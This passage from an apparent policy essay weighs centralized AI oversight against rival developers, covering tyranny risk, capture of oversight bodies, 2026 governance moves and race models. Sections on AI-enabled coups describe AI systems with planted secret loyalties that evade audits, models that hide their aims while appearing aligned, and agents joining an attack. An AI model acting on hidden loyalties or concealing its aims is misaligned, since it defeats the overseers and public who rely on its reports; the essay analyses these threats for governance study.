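| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

In these estimates, the survival of separate countries matters far more than any other factor. The figures also imply that he put the chance of a single world state at about one in five at most, since a higher chance would push the overall risk above 5 per cent. The genetic example is closer to the argument about AI. He thinks individuals would use a powerful technology for diverse ends, while a government might use it to breed conformity, so he recommends freedom for individuals and heavy scrutiny for governments.

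If an AI oversight authority raised the chance of a single world state by ten percentage points, it would add about 2.5 points to the chance of a lasting tyranny, on Caplan's figures. That is well below the illustrative threshold of 12 points, which assumed that control greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe, but above the one-point threshold for a world where distributed defence works almost as well as control. Caplan's estimates predate any sign that AI might solve the problem of succession, so someone persuaded by Finnveden and his co-authors might reasonably raise all of them.

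An authority with a narrow job could plausibly lead towards a world state. In Caplan's environmental example, governments find it hopeless to negotiate a treaty for each problem, so they sign a general one and press the hold-outs to join. The agency that enforces it needs power over energy, farming and industry, and ends up running much of its members' domestic policy. He sees the European Union as a sign that countries can give up a good deal of sovereignty without being conquered. An authority over AI might follow the same path, since companies in almost every industry use AI. Caplan describes a "particularly scary scenario" in which exaggerated fears of doom become the rationale for world government.

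Bostrom objected in correspondence with Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin democratically, but that if it later decayed, no free country would remain as a safety valve. His reply is sound, but it doesn't show that decay is likely, and he himself puts the chance of lasting totalitarian rule under a single world state at 25 per cent.

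### Do emergency powers outlast the emergency?

Caplan's road to a world state depends on governments keeping powers they acquire for a particular danger. Robert Higgs, an economic historian, made the best-known argument that they do, in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He describes how the American federal government expanded in the world wars and the Great Depression, then gave up only some of its new powers, so that it grew like a ratchet. According to a summary from the F. A. Hayek Program, the lasting changes included new agencies, larger budgets, reduced liberties and different attitudes about what government is for. Higgs did not think a crisis alone was enough to cause this growth, and he gave ideology a large role.

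Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney tested a claim close to this one. In *Autocratization by Decree*, they studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. For instance, if the ordinary risk were 4 per cent a year, the risk during an emergency would be 7 per cent. An earlier version of their paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), gave 59 per cent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In that version they compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. A leader who already means to weaken democracy has a good reason to declare an emergency. Their finding also covers only erosion during an emergency, not which powers survive it.

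Other evidence counts against the ratchet. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined American federal spending since 1800. The raw figures appear to show ratchets after the Civil War, both world wars and the Depression. Once Holcombe allowed for war-related spending and for the way each year's spending resembles the last, he could clearly identify only those of the First World War and the Depression. Caplan wrote in an Econlib post (2014) that he had believed Higgs's story for over a decade, until he read a critique by the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen observed that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy.

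In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs answers that economists wrongly treated his hypothesis as a claim about spending alone. He has a point, particularly for AI, because a power to search a data centre or seize a computer would barely show in a national budget. But a claim about powers, precedents and attitudes is harder to test, and the best statistical evidence concerns spending.

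Legal limits on emergency powers hold more often than the ratchet argument might suggest. About 90 per cent of constitutions provide for emergencies, according to *State of Emergency* (2024). *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examined 853 emergency declarations and identified 115 as unconstitutional, fewer than one in seven. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to break the rules. Declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them, perhaps because this requirement added another rule that governments could break. The ratchet seems to be a real tendency in some crises, which is a good reason to put expiry dates on emergency controls over AI but not enough to show that those controls would become permanent.

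### Inspecting data centres and watching people

An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre learns nothing about who attended a protest. This is probably the best objection to the claim that any apparatus able to prevent catastrophe could sustain a tyranny. It applies to the most practical proposals, which start with large training runs in a few easily detected buildings. The writer Robert Wright, whom Caplan quotes, made a similar case about biological weapons. He would rather let an international inspectorate search his freezer for anthrax, in the unlikely event that evidence pointed there, than live in fear of an attack. Caplan calls this "best-case thinking", but his answer concerns world government, and an inspectorate with a short list of buildings would be far more limited.

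A stronger decentralist reply is that the list may not stay short. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips to train, and better methods halve the number every year. After ten years it would take about 100. An authority determined to keep that capability out of all private hands would by then have to inspect many firms and universities, and eventually homes. The apparatus would grow even if no one abused its power, because its officials kept to their original goal. An authority that supervised only the largest training runs of its day would have no such reason to expand. Preventing misuse favors the kind of authority that expands, because a model that can help design a pathogen stays dangerous after it becomes cheap to train.

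### Tyranny without a safety regime

People can lose their freedom without any AI safety regime, so a control apparatus can be blamed only for the tyranny it adds. Huq and Ginsburg (2018), two legal scholars, found that the risk of a rapid collapse of democracy had fallen over the previous quarter-century, while the risk of slow erosion had risen sharply. By erosion they mean that competitive elections, rights of speech and association, and the rule of law all decline at the same time. They judged that danger "clear and present" in the United States and thought the constitutional safeguards against it were weak. The Israel Democracy Institute gives India and Hungary as examples. In India, the Modi government used emergency measures and a constitutional change to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir in 2018–2019, and increasingly passed counterterrorism laws that restrict civil liberties.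 In Hungary, democracy declined quickly after Viktor Orbán came to power in 2010.

None of these governments needed an AI oversight authority, and a government like these could buy or build the tools Buterin fears without one. Decentralists can fairly say that an oversight authority would give such a government a head start, but they have to estimate how large it would be, which depends largely on the authority's powers.

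Weak oversight may even add to the danger, if it lets one company or state gain an overwhelming lead in AI and use it to seize power. Bostrom also suggested to Caplan that a nation that made a breakthrough in AI might subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan thought modern communications made it highly implausible that the first mover could keep a monopoly for long enough. The best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which supports him to some extent. That gap is less reassuring if a developer keeps its best system secret, or if a few months are enough to seize power. A test that a regulator applies to every leading developer, and an inspector who can report a secret military project, would reduce this danger, even if they increased others.

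### Which forms of control the premise reaches

The risk of lasting tyranny depends on whether enforcement must extend to ordinary people, whether freer countries survive as an example and a refuge, and whether those who run the control apparatus gain AI that could replace their own officials and soldiers.

| Form of control | Must it watch ordinary people? | Could it remove the example of freer countries? | Would its holders gain AI to replace officials and soldiers? |
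|---|---|---|---|
| A national institute that tests models but cannot forbid them | No | No | No |
| National licences for very large training runs | No, unless the threshold keeps falling | No | Only if the government also takes the models |
| International inspection of data centres | No, unless the threshold keeps falling | Only if the body gains wider powers | No |
| A national ban on open weights that covers private users | Yes | No | No |
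| One licensed developer for the whole world | Only to stop secret rivals | Partly | Yes |
| Universal monitoring under global governance | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The premise that a control apparatus could become a lasting tyranny has little force against testing or against inspection of a short list of sites. It is strong against universal monitoring under a world body, which would both extend a bad government's reach and remove its foreign critics. A single worldwide developer is nearly as worrying, even though it would require little spying on the public, because whoever ran it would control the only systems able to do a state's work without its employees.

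It is harder to judge whether a worldwide ban on the most powerful AI would make a lasting tyranny more likely. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes preventing the development of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence and building other things instead. A ban that bound governments as well as companies would deny a would-be tyrant the means that Finnveden et al. describe, though somebody would still need enough power to enforce it on every state. If the ban exempted national security agencies, the governments best placed to misuse those means would keep them.

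## Capture of an oversight authority by insiders, factions or foreign states

An oversight authority can also go wrong without gaining new power, if it is captured and comes to serve someone other than the public. The decentralists' second premise is that either capture or abuse by the authority's own operators is probable. They can draw many examples from the history of wiretapping, encryption, airline regulation and arms inspection. But the captors' gains varied considerably, and few of the cases resemble a step towards tyranny.

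Insiders with legitimate access may use an authority's powers for their own ends. A faction or an industry may steer its decisions, often openly, through appointments, lobbying and superior expertise. A foreign state may gain control of its tools or information without anyone inside noticing. Who discovers the capture and how long that takes also matter, because an authority over AI might not have years to find out.

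### Insiders and the Athens wiretaps

Telephone companies install interception equipment so that police with a warrant can listen to a suspect's calls. In 2004 somebody used that equipment to spy on the Greek government. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs what happened at Vodafone Greece, largely from testimony to a parliamentary committee.

On the Ericsson switches that Vodafone used, a lawful tap normally involves two programs. One runs in the switch and copies the call. The other lets staff enter each warrant and keeps a list of requests. An auditor can compare that list with the active taps, and a tap without a request suggests abuse. Vodafone received the copying program in an upgrade in early 2003 but had not bought the program that records requests, so it could not check for unauthorized taps in this way.

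In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed software equivalent to about 6,500 lines of code on three telephone exchanges. The software started taps directly, stored the target numbers in its own part of the memory and hid itself from the list of running programs. Anyone could switch off the log by typing a harmless command followed by six spaces. The software sent copies of the calls on about 100 phones to "shadow" handsets. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, peace activists and an employee of the American embassy.

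In January 2005, an update to the intruders' software stopped some text messages from arriving. Vodafone asked Ericsson to look into what seemed a minor fault, and on 4 March Ericsson reported the rogue software, about seven months after the taps began. Vodafone's chief executive had it removed four days later, which probably warned the intruders. He then informed the prime minister's office instead of going directly to the independent privacy authority. The government did not tell the public until February 2006. By then Vodafone had wiped access logs during an upgrade and destroyed the visitors' book for the relevant period.

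No court has established who was responsible. An insider would have made the early stages much easier, and an Athens company wrote much of Ericsson's software for these switches. Another theory blames an American intelligence agency. Somebody did capture an oversight tool, but the involvement of insiders is only suspected. On his blog, Spinellis relayed security researcher Matt Blaze's conclusion that interception systems built into a network become inviting targets for abuse. Another researcher, Steven Bellovin, agreed but put more weight on logging and procedure, which had both failed in Athens.

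Ordinary misuse by staff is easier to document. In 2013 the inspector general of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, told Senator Charles Grassley of 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused its surveillance systems. One employee posted abroad monitored the phones of foreign women for about five years, until a woman he was in a relationship with told a colleague that she suspected him. The Associated Press counted more than 325 cases between 2013 and 2015 in which American police employees were fired, were suspended or resigned for misusing confidential databases.

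Most such abuse is petty, and much of it comes from jealousy or curiosity. These figures give little support to the fear of tyranny, but they include only the people who got caught, which is a reason to doubt internal supervision.

### How an industry gains its regulator

In the classic account of regulatory capture, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation and uses it for its own benefit. A firm gains a great deal from a rule that keeps out competitors, while each customer loses only a little, so the firm lobbies and the customers mostly don't. Regulators also depend on the industry for information, and sometimes for their next jobs.

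The US Civil Aeronautics Board is a standard example of regulatory capture. From 1938 it decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge, and over the next forty years it admitted no new major carriers. Economists could measure the effect on fares because the board had no authority over flights within one state. In California, an airline outside its control charged roughly half as much as regulated carriers did for similar distances. Congress removed most of the board's powers in 1978 and later closed it.

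The Civil Aeronautics Board complicates the arguments of both sides. It served the established airlines for four decades without anyone breaking the law, so its capture was almost complete. However, the damage was mainly high fares, and an ordinary legislature fixed it. Critics could also point to cheaper flights within California, which the board did not regulate. A world authority over AI would leave no comparable exception, for the same reason that Caplan thinks a world government would leave no freer country as an example.

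The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) analyses an early version of a bill that would have let the state's attorney general appoint private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The attorney general would have had to appoint at least one body and could not have changed that body's plan. Each body would have audited its own independence from the AI industry. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified and that it was one of them.

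The Dispatch asked whether private regulators might bring "another 2008", presumably thinking of the credit-rating agencies, which before the financial crisis gave high grades to mortgage securities whose issuers paid their fees. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach in *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* but advised lawmakers to be careful about who does the certifying. Business groups and consumer lawyers both opposed the draft bill.

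Governor Gavin Newsom signed a very different version on 9 September 2026, together with Assembly Bill 1405. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that developers do not have to commission an audit, and that having commissioned one is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A state agency decides which auditors qualify as "independent verification organizations", and these must report their funding sources every year. Under AB 1405, auditors may not review their own earlier work, have a financial interest that would impair their objectivity, or assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the client in the previous 12 months.

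The politics did not follow Stigler's pattern closely. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bills, while OpenAI supported them. Anthropic wanted to go further than either bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's call for mandatory third-party testing and for power to block a model's release. Large developers can pay for audits more easily than startups can, so their support for compulsory audits deserves suspicion, but voluntary audits keep nobody out of the market. The near-immunity in the first draft was worth far more to developers. It disappeared after a public committee described it and named the sponsor's interest, so open procedure seems to have worked here. Fathom, still the sponsor in July 2026, may yet become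 a certified auditor.

### Foreign states and the tools of control

Since 1994, American law has required telephone companies to build networks that police can tap with a court order. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had entered the networks of several carriers and might have had access to the systems that handle those orders for months or longer. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed the next month that the hackers had copied some information covered by court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

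Standards are another way in. Encryption depends on random numbers, and anyone who can predict them can read the messages. In 2006 NIST, the American standards agency, approved a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. It uses two published points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step it multiplies its secret state s by Q to produce an output, and by P to produce its next state. Suppose that P = dQ for some number d. Then

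d × (sQ) = sP

so anyone who knows d can work out the next state from an output and predict everything that follows. The real generator discards a few bits of each output, but an attacker can recover them by trying about 65,000 possibilities.

Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. NIST withdrew the generator only in 2014, after newspapers used Edward Snowden's leaked documents to report that the NSA was working to weaken encryption standards. Nobody has publicly proved that the agency kept d. But Juniper Networks, an American equipment maker, had used the generator in its firewalls with its own choice of Q, and in 2012 somebody secretly replaced that Q in Juniper's code. A weakness that probably suited the NSA meant that whoever chose the new Q could decrypt traffic passing through the firewalls until Juniper discovered the change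 in December 2015.

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it, and they rigged many of its products so that they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the 1990s and the CIA stayed until 2018. The *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported this in 2020, using an internal CIA history. The customers had intelligence services of their own, yet many kept buying even after suspicions became public in the 1990s.

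The closest precedent for an international AI inspectorate is the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991 to 1998. It borrowed experts and equipment from governments, which let American intelligence work under its cover. In 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that the United States had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in the inspection teams for three years and had intercepted Iraqi military communications without telling the commission's leaders. The reports partly vindicated Iraq, which had long called the inspectors spies. UNSCOM never returned to Iraq, and its replacement employed inspectors directly.

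| What somebody captured | Captor | Time before discovery | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone Greece's interception system | Unknown | About seven months | Ericsson, while investigating lost text messages |
| NSA surveillance, in one employee's case | The employee | About five years | A woman he was seeing |
| Civil Aeronautics Board | Established airlines | Never secret, but it lasted about forty years | Economists who compared fares |
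| Dual_EC_DRBG | Probably the NSA | About a year to suspicion, seven to the leak | Outside cryptographers, then journalists |
| Juniper's firewalls | Unknown | About three years | Juniper's own code review |
| American court-ordered wiretap systems | Hackers linked to China | At least months | American investigators |
| Crypto AG | The CIA and West German intelligence | About fifty years to full disclosure | Journalists with an internal history |
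| UNSCOM | American intelligence | About three years | Journalists |

Suppliers tracing a fault, victims, leakers or reporters usually found the problem, and routine checks inside the captured body rarely did. The list exaggerates this pattern, because abuses that internal auditors stop early seldom become famous. It also omits undiscovered cases, so it is a poor basis for estimating how often capture happens.

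### Captors who no longer need helpers

Nearly all of these discoveries depended on people who noticed something or refused to keep quiet. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence could remove this obstacle for someone trying to seize a state. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects the most likely plotters, and they think a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

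"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three dangers. An AI workforce could be loyal only to the head of an institution, whereas even a dictator today needs soldiers and civil servants who may disobey. AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve everyone while working for whoever planted the loyalty. A model that helps to train its successors might pass its secret loyalty on to them. Finally, a few senior officials or executives might gain exclusive access to capabilities that nobody else can match or even observe.

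An AI oversight authority could be vulnerable in three ways. If its director replaced human inspectors with AI systems that answered only to the director, no human inspectors would be left to leak information or refuse an order. If a foreign service planted a secret loyalty in the model that the authority uses to monitor others, the result would resemble the Athens wiretaps but be much more likely to stay hidden. And if the authority received powerful models for testing before release, perhaps with their safeguards removed, it would temporarily have abilities that courts, legislators and journalists lack.

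Decentralists would welcome some of the remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose. They want AI projects to share frontier systems with several stakeholders, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. But they also want projects to adopt and enforce rules against misuse and to audit their systems for secret loyalties, and governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI and increase oversight of frontier projects. Rejecting oversight would not prevent an AI-enabled coup. The audit is the weak point of their programme. Secret loyalties are dangerous largely because they are hard to detect, and an auditor who finds none may have missed them.

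### The bodies forming in 2026

There is very little to capture in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes a one-page document with four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord is voluntary, imposes no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of supervising compliance. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies will meet to develop the standards themselves.

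Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells such assurance services, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is a good one. An industry that writes its own standards and can choose its own examiners already has much of what Stigler thought industries wanted from regulators. The accord therefore adds almost nothing to the risk of tyranny, but it may not reduce the risk of catastrophe by much.

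Secrecy makes capture harder to spot. In August, Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the federal government did not plan to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release. Only selected companies, participating voluntarily, would know the details. Smaller laboratories were unhappy, according to the title of Nolan's (2026) newsletter, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Officials may have good security reasons to hide particular tests, such as those for biological weapons, but if the whole framework is secret, an excluded competitor cannot tell whether they apply the same rules to everyone.

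Trump's Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, is more exposed to a political faction. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, heads it. He has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), and his first task is to keep America the world leader in AI. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior Pentagon technology official and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director and a former managing partner at a16z. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also advises the president on AI.

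The Force is not yet an oversight authority that can license or stop AI development. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes that Trump has not said what powers it will have. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that its charter covers reviewing AI risks and how the government learns of incidents, with a report due within 120 days. If Congress or the president later gave it enforcement powers, the present arrangement would be a poor one, because the same officials would promote and police the industry and nobody outside the White House would supervise them. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role in nuclear power, and Congress split it in 1974 because the two jobs conflicted.

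The European Union's AI Office can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models and support fines. It is part of the European Commission, so it is less independent than a separate agency would be, but 27 governments, the European Parliament and the EU's courts all have some power over the Commission. Industry influence looks like the more serious risk. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, complained in 2025 that large developers had privileged access while experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

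The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, published a draft treaty in 2025. Under its terms, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and monitors even fairly small clusters of advanced chips. The two rivals would watch each other, which gives some protection against capture by either. But to find hidden sites, the coalition would probably need help from national intelligence services. UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspectorate in Iraq, also depended on such help, and a government that suspected the coalition's inspectors of spying could cite Iraq's experience to justify refusing them entry.

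### Institutions that survive capture

Defenders of central control reply that courts, tax offices and weapons inspectors sometimes serve the wrong people, but countries are still better off with them. In Pennsylvania, two judges took money connected to private detention centres to which one of them was sending children. After a legal charity pressed the case, the state's supreme court threw out thousands of convictions in 2009. In 1972 the White House gave the head of the American tax service a list of political opponents to investigate. The treasury secretary told him to do nothing, and he locked the list in a safe. The UN weapons inspectorate in Iraq, UNSCOM, destroyed large quantities of chemical weapons while American intelligence was exploiting it. Investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no remaining stockpiles, only scattered old munitions.

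I think this reply defeats any argument that treats capture by itself as disqualifying. Decentralists also need to argue that a captured AI authority would be unusually hard to repair. In their comparison, the extra risk of lasting tyranny, c, is roughly the chance of capture multiplied by the chance that a captured authority brings about such a tyranny. If the chance of capture is 50 per cent and the chance that it leads to lasting tyranny is 2 per cent, c is only one percentage point. If the authority also controls the world's only advanced AI, the chance that capture leads to lasting tyranny might be 20 per cent, which would make c ten points. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the authority's powers matter more than whether somebody eventually captures it.

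Capture also reduces the benefit of control. Suppose again that an honest authority would cut the chance of catastrophe by six percentage points, and a captured one would not cut it at all. If the chance of capture is 50%, the expected benefit falls to three points. If a lasting tyranny is half as bad as the catastrophe, the added risk of tyranny needed to make control the worse choice falls from 12 points to six. A regulator that quietly waives tests for a favoured company would reduce the benefit of control in this way even if it never threatened anyone's liberty.

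The comparison with courts and tax offices is weaker in the circumstances that Davidson and colleagues describe. The tax commissioner could refuse because the president needed him, and a higher court could overturn the Pennsylvania judgments because the corruption had not reached it. An authority that runs on loyal AI has fewer people able to refuse, and a world authority has no higher body to overturn its decisions. The defenders' reply is therefore strong for a national regulator with human staff, but fairly weak for a world body that holds the most capable models.

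### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest protection is to give the authority little that anyone would want to steal or misuse. Limiting inspection to large training runs does this, but it misses dangerous models that need less computing power, and the protection weakens if the list of inspected sites keeps growing.

Sharing control among several states makes it harder for one government or faction to take over. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose a version of this within democracies, in which many centres of authority check one another, as in federalism and the separation of powers. They accept that their mechanisms require a political system able to distribute power, and they leave authoritarian states for separate study. A treaty that included China could not set those states aside. Joint control is also slow, since a member can use a veto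 to protect its own developers. In addition, every government that sends inspectors gains an opportunity to spy. An oversight authority that employs inspectors directly, as UNSCOM's successor did, reduces that opportunity but has more difficulty recruiting specialists from national laboratories.

Outside audits address the failure that let the Athens wiretaps go unnoticed. One organisation should keep the list of authorised actions and another the record of what the system did, so that an intruder has to corrupt both. For AI, independent examiners also need expensive access to the models. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reproduces a report that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR did the work with a model from the same family as those that had carried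 out the attack. Despite this dependence, its August 2026 report contained embarrassing findings, including that about 700 agents had joined in. It would be safer if developers paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the auditors, although whoever assigned them would become a target. Each additional auditor could also leak a model or its secrets.

California's executive order of 18 September asked experts to consider a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models, according to Mondaq. A switch that could stop a misaligned AI could also let a hostile state shut down services that millions of people use. Bostrom's safeguard of requiring permission from several independent parties would make that harder, but it would also delay the response to a real emergency.

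An expiry date forces supporters to defend an authority again after the panic that created it. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which the NSA used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, was passed in 2001 with an expiry date. Congress extended it several times while the bulk programme was secret. After Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, the next deadline gave reformers leverage, and Congress ended bulk collection under that section in 2015. The power lapsed in 2020 when legislators could not agree to renew it. The expiry date therefore worked, but only after a leak had revealed what legislators were renewing. An expiry date would be riskier for an authority that keeps dangerous AI models out of private hands, because a lapse of a few weeks could be long enough for someone to publish a model's weights, which could not then be recalled.

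## One sanctioned developer or many rivals: which catches misalignment sooner

The decentralists' fourth premise is that many rival developers and open models would catch a dangerous system at least as well as a single approved developer would. If so, an oversight authority may provide little safety to lose through capture, and even a small added risk of tyranny makes control the worse choice. Rival developers raise different questions from open models, because a company can test a competitor's system without anybody publishing the weights. Rivals might also build more misaligned models than a single developer would and still notice them sooner.

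### Time and security

When a developer's systems reach a critical level of ability, its safety staff may need time to build and test further safeguards. A developer without rivals can take that time, but Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that a company can spare little of it when rivals are close behind.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds an argument about security. Security matters for misalignment because a stolen copy of a model is outside its developer's supervision, and because theft shortens the lead that would have allowed a pause. A merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them and probably the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target,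 so attacks might come earlier and be more serious, and a very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought expects merging to make theft harder but the motive for it stronger, and doesn't know which effect would be larger.

A single Western project would also leave China in the race. Pooling American chips might lengthen the American lead and so allow a longer pause later. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. And if Washington justified the merger as a way to beat China, stopping at the crucial moment would be politically harder. Only a worldwide monopoly would end the race. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues for one, on condition that the project limits the leading country's ability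 to become a dictatorship. Decentralists doubt that anyone could enforce that condition.

Bostrom takes no side on the number of developers. He proposes that investors all over the world should be able to buy shares in the companies that build artificial general intelligence (AGI), under rules set by the host government, and he says this works with one company or several. If AGI is just another general-purpose technology, he thinks competition is better because it brings faster progress and cheaper products. If it carries extraordinary risks, such as misaligned superintelligence, a closely coordinated process may be necessary, and a government could license only one company or force the others to merge with it. The proposal differs considerably from the world government in his earlier paper, and he wrote in a preamble that he was not putting it forward out of great conviction.

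### What rivals could add

Competitors have the expertise to recognise malpractice at another laboratory and a commercial reason to expose it. Forethought lists other ways competition might improve safety. Companies might publish safety research to look responsible, and they might build safer systems if customers want them and can tell the difference. Customers can tell when a chatbot is rude or unreliable, but a model that hides its aims behaves well in front of them, so the market rewards models that only appear aligned as readily as models that are.

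Forethought also thinks a single project could more easily give its AI a secret loyalty, because fewer independent experts could discover it. Its best guess is that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good, but it is very uncertain and says readers shouldn't be confident in the opposite view.

That guess rests mainly on the danger of concentrated power. On misalignment, Forethought claims only that merging would not reduce the risk much, since governments could probably regulate the worst effects of racing between companies. It also puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, which is lower than many people who work on the problem put it, and concedes that a higher figure could change its conclusion. Forethought had not modelled the trade-off.

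### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the argument against many developers. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, from 0 when they don't mind who wins to 1 when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, capability matters much more than cutting corners.

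Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s × e / µ = 1 / n, which gives s = µ / (e × n)

and teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. Extra rivals make things worse because a team that will probably lose anyway has little to lose by gambling. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of a half, while five teams choose a fifth.

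More information usually makes the race more dangerous. If all the teams know one another's capability, the leader takes only as many precautions as it can without tempting the runner-up to cut its own safety and overtake. That level of precaution equals its lead divided by e, so a leader with a close rival takes almost none. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two sets of values.

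| What each team knows | Two hostile teams, where cutting corners pays (µ = 1, e = 1) | Five such teams | Two less hostile teams, where skill matters more (µ = 5, e = 0.5) | Five such teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams lower the risk only where skill matters a lot and each team knows just its own capability. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a larger field makes it less likely that a weak team wins. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real laboratories were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which route would work. Every major model is now publicly ranked, so developers in 2026 are much nearer to the bottom row, where teams know one another's capabilities.

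The model is good evidence about how much effort developers put into safety, but it leaves out the main benefit decentralists claim for rivals, that they can inspect one another and notice faults before a disaster. No one in the model does this, and the first AI built determines the outcome. The model also assumes that a lone developer would take full precautions, because the only reason to skimp on safety is to beat a rival. A real monopolist could be complacent, mistaken about its own methods, or under orders to hurry.

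Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, as well as by merging teams. Halving enmity in the hostile case would cut the risk from 50 per cent to zero for two ignorant teams, and from 80 to 60 per cent for five. Bostrom's later plan to let foreign rivals buy shares in the leading company would also reduce enmity, because a shareholder loses less when that company wins.

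### Weakest links and best shots

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described two ways a group's safety can depend on its members. It can depend on the weakest link, as when each landowner on an island maintains one stretch of sea wall and the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. It can also depend on the best shot, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

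If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of building a misaligned model, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent, and the chance that all five do is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent. Compared with a single developer with the same 10 per cent risk, five are about four times as dangerous if one misaligned model is enough to cause catastrophe, but ten thousand times safer if one sound model is enough to prevent it.

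The result of the second calculation depends mostly on the assumption that developers fail independently. Suppose half of each developer's risk comes from a method they all use, which has a 5 per cent chance of failing everywhere at once.

| Developers | At least one misaligned model | No sound model |
|---|---|---|
| One, with a 10% risk | 10% | 10% |
| One, which uses the extra time to cut its risk to 3% | 3% | 3% |
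| Five independent ones, each with a 10% risk | 41% | 0.001% |
| Five with a 10% risk each, half of it shared | 27.5% | 5% |

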